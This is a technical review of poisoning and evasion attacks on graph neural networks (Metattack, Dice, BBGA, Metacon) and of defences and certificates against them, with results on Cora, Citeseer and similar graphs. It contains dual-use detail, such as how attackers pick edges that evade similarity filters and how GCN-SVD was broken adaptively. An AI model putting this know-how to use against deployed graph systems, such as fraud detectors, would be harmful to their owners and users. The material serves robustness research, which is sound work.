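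Degree and distance do matter to some extent. *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) added random edges to five graphs at r = 5% and trained a GCN on each result. Joining low-degree nodes did more damage than joining high-degree ones, as the GCN's degree weights would predict, and joining distant nodes did more damage than joining nearby ones. The paper's attack, also called Structack, picks the least central nodes and pairs them to make the two nodes' positions in the network as dissimilar as possible. It uses no labels or features, yet the paper reports that it does nearly as much damage as attacks that use them.

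Connecting distant nodes probably wouldn't improve Dice much. Distance helps an attacker without labels because distant nodes are more likely to belong to different classes, and Dice already selects by class. Targeting low-degree nodes could help more, because Dice wastes some insertions on well-connected nodes, whose neighborhood averages hardly change. But Meta-Self's preference for low-degree nodes is too slight to convincingly explain the fivefold gap.

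### Distance from the training nodes

If 10% of the nodes have labels, about 1% of random flips will be between two training nodes, 18% will involve one, and 81% none. Zhan and Pei (2022) counted where four attacks made their flips on Cora at r = 5% in *Dealing with the unevenness*, the extended journal version of *Black-box Gradient Attack*.

| Attack | Two training nodes | One | None | GCN accuracy |
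|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 10.6% | 89.0% | 0.5% | 76.0% |
| PGD | 22.0% | 77.2% | 0.8% | 80.5% |
| Dice | 1.1% | 17.3% | 81.6% | 81.3% |
| Random insertions | 1.0% | 17.1% | 81.9% | 82.3% |

Metattack placed nearly all its flips at training nodes, while Dice spread its flips as evenly as random selection would. With 253 flips, Metattack changed an average of 1.1 edges at each training node and Dice changed 0.2. The average node in this graph has only four neighbours.

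The concentration becomes extreme at larger budgets. At r = 20%, flips between training nodes already outnumber the original edges between them, so the local perturbation rate is above 100%. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* found that the rate also exceeded 100% at r = 25% for edges between a training node and any other node.

Zhan and Pei then tested whether the location of the flips explains the damage. They limited one version of Metattack to flips that involved a training node and barred another from making them. The table shows the GCN's accuracy on Cora.

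| Attack | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 76.0 | 71.3 | 63.7 | 57.2 | 52.0 |
| Metattack, training nodes only | 77.0 | 71.6 | 65.3 | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| Metattack, training nodes barred | 81.0 | 78.8 | 76.9 | 75.0 | 73.2 |
| Dice | 81.3 | 79.6 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 |

Without access to the training nodes, Metattack did about as much damage as Dice. On Cora-ML at r = 20%, the GCN's accuracy under attack was 70.7% with this restriction and 47.0% without it. Metattack could still use meta-gradients to choose nodes with harmful features or low degrees elsewhere in the graph, so these choices can't account for most of the extra damage it usually does. They may still help somewhat, since the restricted attack matched Dice without knowing the true classes of the unlabelled nodes.

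### How the false edges mislead training

At r = 25% on Cora, Metattack left the average training node with 42% of its neighbours in its own class, compared with 70% for the other nodes. The GCN therefore learned from nodes whose neighbourhoods were quite unlike those of the nodes it had to classify.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, call this mismatch a distribution shift. They average the features in each node's neighbourhood, then compare how these averages are distributed among training and test nodes of the same class. For a simplified graph with two classes, they prove that a fixed number of false edges among the training nodes causes a larger shift when there are fewer training nodes.

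Suppose every node has k neighbours and a fraction t of the nodes have labels. If the attacker adds all the false edges between training nodes, each of these nodes gains

r·k / t

false neighbours on average. With k = 4, r = 5% and t = 10%, that is two per training node. If the attacker spreads the same edges over the whole graph, each node gains only 0.2.

In the one-layer example, a class A training node with four class A neighbours has a mean score of 1. Adding two class B neighbours lowers it to 3/7, or 0.43, while the test nodes stay at 1. Spreading the insertions evenly would lower the typical mean to about 0.92 for both training and test nodes. Dice spreads its flips this way, so it makes the task slightly harder overall but creates little mismatch between training and testing.

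Li and colleagues tested this idea by turning Metattack's false edges between training and test nodes into one-way edges. The attack did more damage than the two-way version when only the training node received features through the edge, and much less when only the test node did. Disturbing both ends seems to shift the training and test neighbourhoods in the same direction, which partly cancels the effect.

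Metattack does more damage when the training set is smaller, as the theory predicts. At r = 5%, it lowered a GCN's accuracy on Citeseer by 3.5 points when 10% of the nodes were labeled and by 17.7 points when only 20 nodes per class were. On Cora, the losses were 7.2 and 17.4 points.

Metattack placed its flips differently when the training set was larger. On Cora at r = 10%, the GCN lost 11.9 points when 10% of the nodes had labels. When half had labels, Metattack spread its flips almost evenly and the loss fell to 4.2 points. When 90% had labels, it concentrated them on the few test nodes and the loss rose to 14.3 points. Dice's disadvantage therefore depends partly on the usual experimental set-up, in which the training nodes are a small, known group.

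### Location is not enough

PGD also made 99% of its flips at training nodes in Zhan and Pei's test, yet the drop in accuracy was less than one point larger than with Dice. A larger shift doesn't necessarily cause more errors. In the one-layer example, a model trained on means of 0.43 for class A and −0.43 for class B would still put its decision boundary at zero and correctly classify test nodes with means of 1 and −1.

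Li and colleagues compared two attacks that raised the loss on the training nodes but computed the gradient differently. On Cora at r = 10%, both made at least 98% of their flips at training nodes. The attack that used the full meta-gradient lowered the GCN's accuracy to 73.4%, while the one that treated the weights as fixed lowered it only to 79.6%, the same as Dice in Zhan and Pei's tests. To beat Dice clearly, the attacker had to choose flips at the training nodes for their effect on the learned weights.

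Dice uses the true labels of the test nodes, which surrogate attacks lack, but this extra information helps little. When Li and colleagues gave Metattack the true labels of all nodes, the GCN's accuracy fell by at most two more percentage points on Cora and less than one on Citeseer. Knowing which nodes the victim will train on is more useful, and Dice doesn't use that information.

### Attacking without the training set

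An attacker who doesn't know the victim's training nodes loses most of this advantage. Li and colleagues ran Metattack and PGD using one random set of training nodes, then trained the victim on another. Both attacks did little more damage than random flips.

BBGA, the attack that replaces true labels with groups from spectral clustering, is meant for this situation. It trains five surrogates, each on a different fifth of the nodes, and uses them to compute five meta-gradient scores for every possible flip. At each step, it discards the half of the node pairs whose scores vary most, then makes the permitted flip with the highest total score.

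Combining the five scores favours flips that harm the victim model regardless of which nodes it trains on. BBGA spread its flips about as evenly as Dice did, and 81% of BBGA's flips involved no training node at r = 20%.

Zhan and Pei also gave guessed labels to Metattack and Dice, and they chose new training nodes for the victim before each of ten runs. The table shows the GCN's misclassification rate.

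| Attack | Cora, 20% | Cora, 40% | Citeseer, 20% | Citeseer, 40% | Cora-ML, 20% | Cora-ML, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBGA | 23.9 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 30.3 | 45.1 |
| Metattack | 22.6 | 26.8 | 27.2 | 30.6 | 28.1 | 36.8 |
| Dice | 21.4 | 25.7 | 27.9 | 30.9 | 25.8 | 34.1 |
| Random insertions | 21.3 | 25.8 | 27.3 | 30.0 | 24.8 | 30.8 |

Metattack no longer had a consistent lead over Dice. Zhan and Pei ranked the four attacks across 60 combinations of three graphs, five victim models and four budgets. BBGA had the best average rank, 1.6, followed by Metattack at 2.4, Dice at 2.5 and random insertions at 3.5. BBGA's lead over Metattack and Dice was statistically significant, but Metattack's lead over Dice was not.

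BBGA shows that choosing edges well can still help an attack when the flips are spread evenly, but the budgets it uses are very large. Zhan and Pei acknowledge that an attack generally needs a higher perturbation rate when the training set is unknown.

### Reducing the bias towards training nodes

Concentrating flips almost entirely on training nodes may not be the best strategy, even for an attacker who knows which nodes those are. Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, traced the concentration to Metattack's surrogate training loss, which covers only the labelled nodes, so flips far from them hardly affect the learned weights and get low scores. When Yoon and colleagues kept the weights fixed, the flips spread out, but the attack became much weaker.

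Their attack, Metacon, keeps the training steps but adds a second loss that covers the unlabelled nodes:

L_surrogate = L_labelled + λ·L_contrastive

To calculate the contrastive loss, Metacon makes a second version of the graph with some edges dropped. The loss is low if the surrogate gives each unlabelled node similar class probabilities in both versions, and gives different nodes different probabilities. This loss lets an edge between two unlabelled nodes affect the surrogate's training, so the edge can get a high meta-gradient score.

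The full method compares every pair of nodes and needed 22.4 GB of memory on Cora. A variant, Metacon-D, compares the columns of the probability table instead and needed 6.3 GB, not much more than Metattack's 5.5 GB. The results table shows a GCN's accuracy at r = 5%, averaged over five runs. Dice again used true labels in these runs.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
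| None | 83.6 | 73.9 | 95.0 | 85.3 |
| Dice | 82.3 | 73.1 | 89.7 | 84.2 |
| BBGA | 82.7 | 73.4 | 87.7 | 84.9 |
| Metattack | 76.9 | 65.9 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| Metacon-D | 75.3 | 63.9 | 75.2 | 75.7 |

Metacon-D made more flips between unlabelled nodes than Metattack did, and lowered accuracy by a further 0.7 to 2.0 points. The smallest gain, on Cora-ML, is within the variation between runs. BBGA did slightly less damage than Dice on the three citation graphs, so its advantage over Dice at larger budgets doesn't seem to hold at a 5% budget when Dice has the true labels.

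Dice and BBGA spread their flips even more than Metacon does, so spreading isn't what makes Metacon effective. Metacon can still attack the training nodes when that is the best use of a flip, but it also considers edges that Metattack would overlook. The second loss must suit the task as well. When Yoon and colleagues replaced it with a loss that trained the surrogate to predict missing edges, the attack was weaker than ordinary Metattack, leaving the GCN with 70.2% accuracy on Citeseer.

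### What does beating Dice prove?

Dice is a useful control because it shows how much damage comes from mixing the classes without choosing nodes carefully. If a gradient-based attack does no more damage than Dice, the gradients haven't made it more effective. In Yoon and colleagues' tests on Citeseer, EpoAtk, a variant of Metattack, made all its flips at labelled nodes but left the GCN with 73.0% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for Dice. Dice is also much faster than Metattack, taking 0.04 seconds compared with 129 seconds in Li and colleagues' tests on Citeseer at r = 5%.

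An attack may beat Dice in a poisoning test only because it uses knowledge of the training nodes. A better control would give Dice the same knowledge. Li and colleagues improved Dice by aiming its edge flips at the training nodes on Cora and Citeseer. On a large citation graph where the test set was smaller than the training set, they aimed the flips at the test nodes instead.

They also built a simple attack that needs no gradients through the graph. It only adds edges between nodes of different classes, uses only nodes of below-average degree and, when the training set is small, attaches every edge to a training node. For unlabeled nodes, it uses the classes predicted by a GCN. On Citeseer, it ran in a fraction of a second and did about as much damage as Metattack, and more at low perturbation rates. Much of Metattack's lead over Dice on that graph therefore seems to come from a few simple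 patterns in its choice of edges, which an attacker can copy without meta-gradients.

In an evasion attack, the model's weights are already fixed, so flips at the training nodes can't change them. On Citeseer at r = 5%, PR-BCD made 92% of its flips between test nodes. Dice would make about 81% of its flips away from the training nodes by chance, so it wastes little of its budget on training nodes. If an evasion attack does much more damage than Dice, the advantage more likely comes from finding nodes with small margins and putting enough flips at each one to change its prediction.

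## How well do defences hold against these attacks?

Most harmful flips add an edge between two nodes that have little in common. Many defences try to detect such edges, or related signs in the graph as a whole, and delete or weaken the suspect edges. An attacker who knows how a defence detects edges can often choose ones that it will miss.

### Filtering out dissimilar neighbours

GCN-Jaccard, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2019, cleans the graph before training. It scores each edge by the Jaccard similarity of its two nodes:

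J(u,v) = features that both nodes have / features that at least one of them has

Two papers with 20 words each and 5 words in common score 5/35, or 0.14. The defence deletes every edge whose score is at or below a threshold, then trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph.

GNNGuard adjusts the edges inside the model, before each layer. It compares nodes by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two feature vectors point in the same direction. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, its published code drops edges with a similarity below 0.1 and weights the rest in proportion to their similarity. If a node's three neighbours have similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, the third is dropped and the other two get weights of 0.56 and 0.44, before some further rescaling. For the first layer, GNNGuard compares the original features, much as GCN-Jaccard does. For the second, it compares the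 first layer's output, so it may drop a neighbour that shares some words with the target but resembles another class.

### Low-rank graphs and robust averages

GCN-SVD works on the adjacency matrix A without using the features. It breaks A down into a sum of simple connection patterns, keeps the strongest ones and gives their sum to a GCN. The reasoning is that the strong patterns describe the graph's main communities, while Nettack's edges mostly affect the weak patterns. Jin and colleagues report that keeping only ten patterns was enough to resist Nettack.

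How much of a new edge survives this step depends on which nodes it joins. Mujkanovic and colleagues approximate the surviving share as

W(u,v) = (P[u,u] + P[v,v]) / 2

where P is the projection onto the patterns that the defence keeps. The diagonal entries of P add up to the number of patterns. With 50 patterns and 2,485 nodes, the average entry is 0.02, so an edge between two average nodes keeps about 2% of its strength. Nodes with many edges tend to have larger entries, and edges between them survive much better.

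Robust aggregation leaves the graph alone and changes how the model averages. Earlier, a class A node with two class A neighbours gained a neighbour with a score of −4, which pulled the mean of 1, 1, 1 and −4 down to −0.25. The median of the same four numbers is 1. The Soft-Median is a compromise between the two. It multiplies each neighbour's weight by a factor proportional to

exp(−c/T)

where c is the neighbour's distance from the median of the neighbourhood and T controls how strictly the model treats outliers. With T = 1, the outlier's factor is e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, and the weighted mean is 0.99. No kind of median helps once false neighbours outnumber the rest, as they can under Nettack's original budget.

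### Which defences should catch Dice?

Dice doesn't use node features, so many of its insertions should join papers with few words in common. Suppose each paper contains 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,433, all equally common. Two random papers then share no words about 75% of the time, and GCN-Jaccard would remove those edges even with its threshold at zero. Real papers share words more often because some words are more common than others.

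A filter can't restore the edges that Dice deletes. In a graph with 10,000 edges and a homophily of 0.80, Dice at r = 10% deletes 500 same-class edges and adds 500 false ones, which lowers homophily to 0.75. Removing all the false edges would raise it only to 7,500/9,500, or 0.789, because the deleted edges would still be missing.

GCN-SVD should suppress most of Dice's insertions too, since random edges rarely join two well-connected nodes. Robust aggregation should limit their effect because, at small budgets, Dice rarely gives a node more than one false neighbour.

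The heuristic attack by Li and colleagues (2023) also adds edges between classes without looking at features. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* tested it at r = 25%. On Cora-ML, an undefended GCN reached 66.4% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for GCN-Jaccard, 73.2% for GNNGuard and 75.8% for GCN-SVD. On Citeseer, the undefended GCN reached 60.1%, and none of the three defences improved on it by more than 1.5 points. Feature filters therefore seem to miss many cross-class edges, even when the attacker does not try to hide them.

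### What the defences throw away

Each of these defences also removes or weakens genuine edges. Defences that compare node features may do this to real citations, because a paper that borrows a method from another field may share few words with the papers it cites. Nodes with misleading features are harmed most, because the neighbours that could correct them look dissimilar. GCN-SVD weakens genuine edges between low-degree nodes, because those edges contribute little to the strong patterns it keeps.

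The problem is worse on heterophilous graphs, where edges between unlike nodes are normal. If fraudsters mostly deal with honest customers, a similarity filter would delete the edges that identify the fraudsters. Robust aggregation has a milder version of this problem, since it gives less weight to a node's few unusual neighbours even when those are the informative ones.

Defences can reduce accuracy even on clean homophilous graphs. The table gives accuracy in percent from tests by Jin and colleagues, who poisoned the graph with Metattack. GCN-Jaccard can't run on PolBlogs because that dataset has no node features.

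| Graph | Perturbation rate | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0% | 83.1 | 82.4 | 78.0 |
| Cora | 5% | 76.7 | 81.0 | 75.7 |
| Cora | 25% | 38.4 | 64.6 | 45.9 |
| Citeseer | 0% | 74.5 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| Citeseer | 25% | 44.3 | 72.5 | 45.3 |
| PolBlogs | 0% | 95.8 | – | 95.0 |
| PolBlogs | 5% | 73.9 | – | 82.6 |
| PolBlogs | 25% | 53.0 | – | 52.8 |

GCN-SVD lowered accuracy by five points on the clean Cora graph and was still behind the undefended GCN at r = 5%. GCN-Jaccard lost only 2.3 points on Citeseer at r = 25%, but Metattack had selected the perturbed edges to damage an ordinary GCN, without accounting for GCN-Jaccard's filter.

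### Attacks designed for the defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences and attacked seven, which they chose before running any experiments. Four were GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, GNNGuard and a Soft-Median model. The other three were ProGNN, which learns a cleaned graph during training; RGCN, which gives less weight to uncertain features; and GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the features.

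Their attacks were adaptive, meaning they used full knowledge of the model, its weights and the defence. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges, and attacks on single nodes could make up to two edge changes for each edge the target had. For comparison, they ran non-adaptive attacks, which computed the edge changes on an undefended GCN and applied the altered graph to the defended model.

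A defence can look strong against a non-adaptive attack because the attack wastes its budget. If GCN-Jaccard deletes eight of an attacker's ten false edges, the attacker has in effect made two changes. An attacker who knows about the filter can avoid the edges it would delete. In the calculation with 20 words per paper, about a quarter of all pairs share a word, so the attacker can still choose from roughly 750,000 pairs on a graph of 2,485 nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues broke GCN-Jaccard with about half an hour of work.

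Breaking GCN-SVD took three days because gradients through its low-rank step are unstable. The attack replaced that step with W, the share of a perturbation that survives it, and this directed the attack towards well-connected nodes. Changing 2% of the edges then lowered the model's accuracy on Cora-ML to below 24%. Against GNNGuard, the attack connected nodes with very similar features and deleted more edges than usual.

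Mujkanovic and colleagues compared results across attack budgets by measuring the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. For global attacks, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a classifier that ignores edges, because below that accuracy the model's owner would do better to discard the graph. Adaptive attacks lowered these robustness scores by 40% on average.

An undefended GCN also has a positive score, so a defence that keeps three fifths of its score has not necessarily kept three fifths of its advantage over the GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than the GCN under global attack, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and the Soft-Median model kept some advantage in some settings. Mujkanovic and colleagues had tuned the defences to make them more robust, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain these results.

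These comparisons may still overstate the robustness of the GCN or the defences, because an attack gives only an upper limit on robustness and a better attack could do more damage. Researchers have spent years refining attacks on the GCN, so Mujkanovic and colleagues think its score is probably closer to its true robustness than the defences' scores are to theirs.

### Would a real attacker know the defence?

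Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers are unlikely to have full knowledge of the victim model, and that non-adaptive attacks are therefore relevant to security. For example, a fraudster who can't see the lender's model may well waste most of a small perturbation budget on edges that a filter deletes.

But an attacker needs much less than full knowledge to get past a simple filter. An attacker who only suspects a similarity filter can choose new neighbours from another class that share some features with the target. Someone using Dice could do this without training a model, and Blackknife already favours similar neighbours.

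Flips designed for one defence can also work against another. Mujkanovic and colleagues took the global flips made for each model on Cora-ML and tested them on the other models. The flips made for ProGNN were especially effective. The researchers suggest testing every new defence on their collection of altered graphs as a minimum. The attack made for the model itself was the strongest in 15 of 16 cases, and GCN-SVD would have seemed partly robust if tested only on graphs made for other models.

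The secrecy argument is therefore better at explaining why a particular attack might fail than at showing that a defence is sound. It is most convincing for a defence like GCN-SVD, whose weakness took specialised work to find, and least convincing for GCN-Jaccard.

### A purification method from 2026

*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* introduces ProGAP, which learns to recognise false edges instead of relying on a fixed rule. It first attacks a large graph with PGD and trains a detector to tell the inserted edges from the original ones. The detector combines a score t from a GCN with the cosine similarity s of the two nodes' features:

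d(u,v) = α·t(u,v) + (1 − α)·s(u,v)

ProGAP then applies the detector to a different graph without retraining it. To adapt the detector, it learns small adjustments, called prompts, to the features of nodes that seem easy to attack, such as those with few edges. It then deletes edges that score below a threshold. Training also uses labels predicted by a classifier that ignores edges.

The table shows the accuracy of the PubMed-trained version in the Metattack tests and the results of the adaptive attacks. "Best rival" is the competing defence that did best in each row.

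| Graph | Attack | GCN | Best rival | ProGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | None | 83.9 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Cora-ML | Metattack, 25% | 60.0 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| Cora-ML | Metattack, 50% | 38.9 | 72.8 | 77.3 |
| Cora-ML | Adaptive poisoning | 64.8 | 70.4 | 75.6 |
| Citeseer | None | 73.2 | 73.7 | 73.2 |
| Citeseer | Metattack, 25% | 57.5 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Citeseer | Metattack, 50% | 41.2 | 65.0 | 69.7 |
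| Citeseer | Adaptive poisoning | 45.6 | 59.8 | 67.7 |

ProGAP seems to withstand Metattack well because it uses both the GCN's score and feature similarity. On Cora at r = 25%, it reached 77.4% accuracy with both, 62.8% without the GCN's score, and 65.7% without feature similarity. The paper also reports that ProGAP beat the other defences under Metattack on two heterophilous graphs, even though its detector had learned from a homophilous one.

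The adaptive results are harder to interpret. The attacker knew the detector, the prompts and the classifier, but the paper gives no budget for these tests and doesn't explain how the attack handled the deletion step, which can block gradients. The attack was weak on at least PubMed, where it lowered the undefended GCN's accuracy only from 84.0% to 82.5%. Adaptive attacks can also stall, as Meta-PGD sometimes did, so the tests may not show how ProGAP performs against the strongest possible attack.

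### Proofs instead of attacks

A certificate avoids this uncertainty because it is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction. In the one-layer example, a class A node with ten class A neighbours has a sum of 11. If every score lies between −1 and 1, each insertion or deletion lowers the sum by at most 1. Ten changes therefore leave it at 1 or more, so the prediction is certified for a budget of ten.

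Real models need a more elaborate argument. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, certified a GNN that first scores each node from its own features and then averages the scores across the graph. Its margin for target t between class y and another class c is

m = Σ π(t,v)·(H[v,y] − H[v,c]), summed over all nodes v

Here H holds the scores, and π(t,v) is the share of time a random walk spends at v if it keeps jumping back to t. Changing edges alters only π. If the lowest possible m is positive for every other class c, the prediction is safe.

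How hard it is to find that lowest value depends on the type of budget. If the only limit is on changes at each node, the method can find it exactly by choosing the most harmful flips at every node separately, recalculating, and repeating until the choices stop changing. The worst flips for a pair of classes are the same for every target, so a graph with seven classes needs at most 49 runs. For any node that fails the test, the method also finds an attack that succeeds.

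A global budget links these choices, because a flip used at one node is no longer available at another. This makes the problem NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Bojchevski and Günnemann solve an easier version that gives a lower bound on m. A positive bound still proves that the prediction is safe, but a negative one doesn't prove that an attack exists.

Per-node limits alone can allow a very large total number of changes. One of their settings allowed each node one change fewer than its number of outgoing edges. On their Cora-ML graph, with 2,995 nodes and 8,416 edges, this allows at least 5,421 changes, or 64% of the number of edges. Adding a global limit let them certify many more nodes, although those tests covered only deletions. The certificates also assume fixed weights, so they apply to evasion but not to poisoning.

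### Certificates against poisoning

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers retrained models by taking a vote. It divides the edges into k groups, trains a separate GNN on each group and predicts the class with the most votes. The two nodes' features determine an edge's group, so each flip affects only one group and changes at most one vote. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction is safe from

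(n₁ − n₂)/2

flips, rounded down, or slightly fewer if the rule for ties favours the runner-up. With 800 models, a lead of 600 votes to 150 withstands about 225 flips. Even a unanimous vote withstands only 400, which is 5% of the edges in Cora-ML and 0.9% of those in PubMed.

Dividing Cora-ML's 7,981 edges among 800 groups leaves each model with about ten. The method therefore trains a first GNN on each group, uses it to find pairs of nodes that probably share a class, and connects each pair before training the final model. The added edges depend only on that group's data, so a false edge still affects only one vote.

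Edge flips cannot affect a classifier that ignores edges, so a certificate is useful only if it guarantees higher accuracy than such a classifier achieves. The paper reports that PGNNCert, an earlier certificate based on voting, never guaranteed this. The table gives accuracy on clean graphs, with 30% of the nodes labelled.

| Graph | Classifier that ignores edges | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% |
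| Citeseer | 70.4% | 67.5% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The new method beat this baseline on Cora-ML and PubMed for a range of budgets, but the possible gain on Cora-ML was small because the edges add little. On Citeseer, ignoring the edges would be more accurate than using this GCN and would completely protect against edge flips.

The certificate may also understate the model's robustness. In a transfer test, flips that Meta-PGD computed on a GCN barely reduced the ensemble's accuracy. This is weak evidence, because the attack did not account for the voting scheme, and nobody has yet built an adaptive attack that does.

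The method also depends on homophily, since it adds edges between nodes that seem to share a class. In tests on synthetic graphs, it began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. It also takes a lot of computation. When the method added as many edges as the original graph had, training one model took 1.9 seconds on Cora-ML and 9.3 seconds on PubMed, so training 800 models would take about 25 minutes on Cora-ML and two hours on PubMed. The best results often required many more added edges, and the method could not scale to a citation graph of 169,343 papers.
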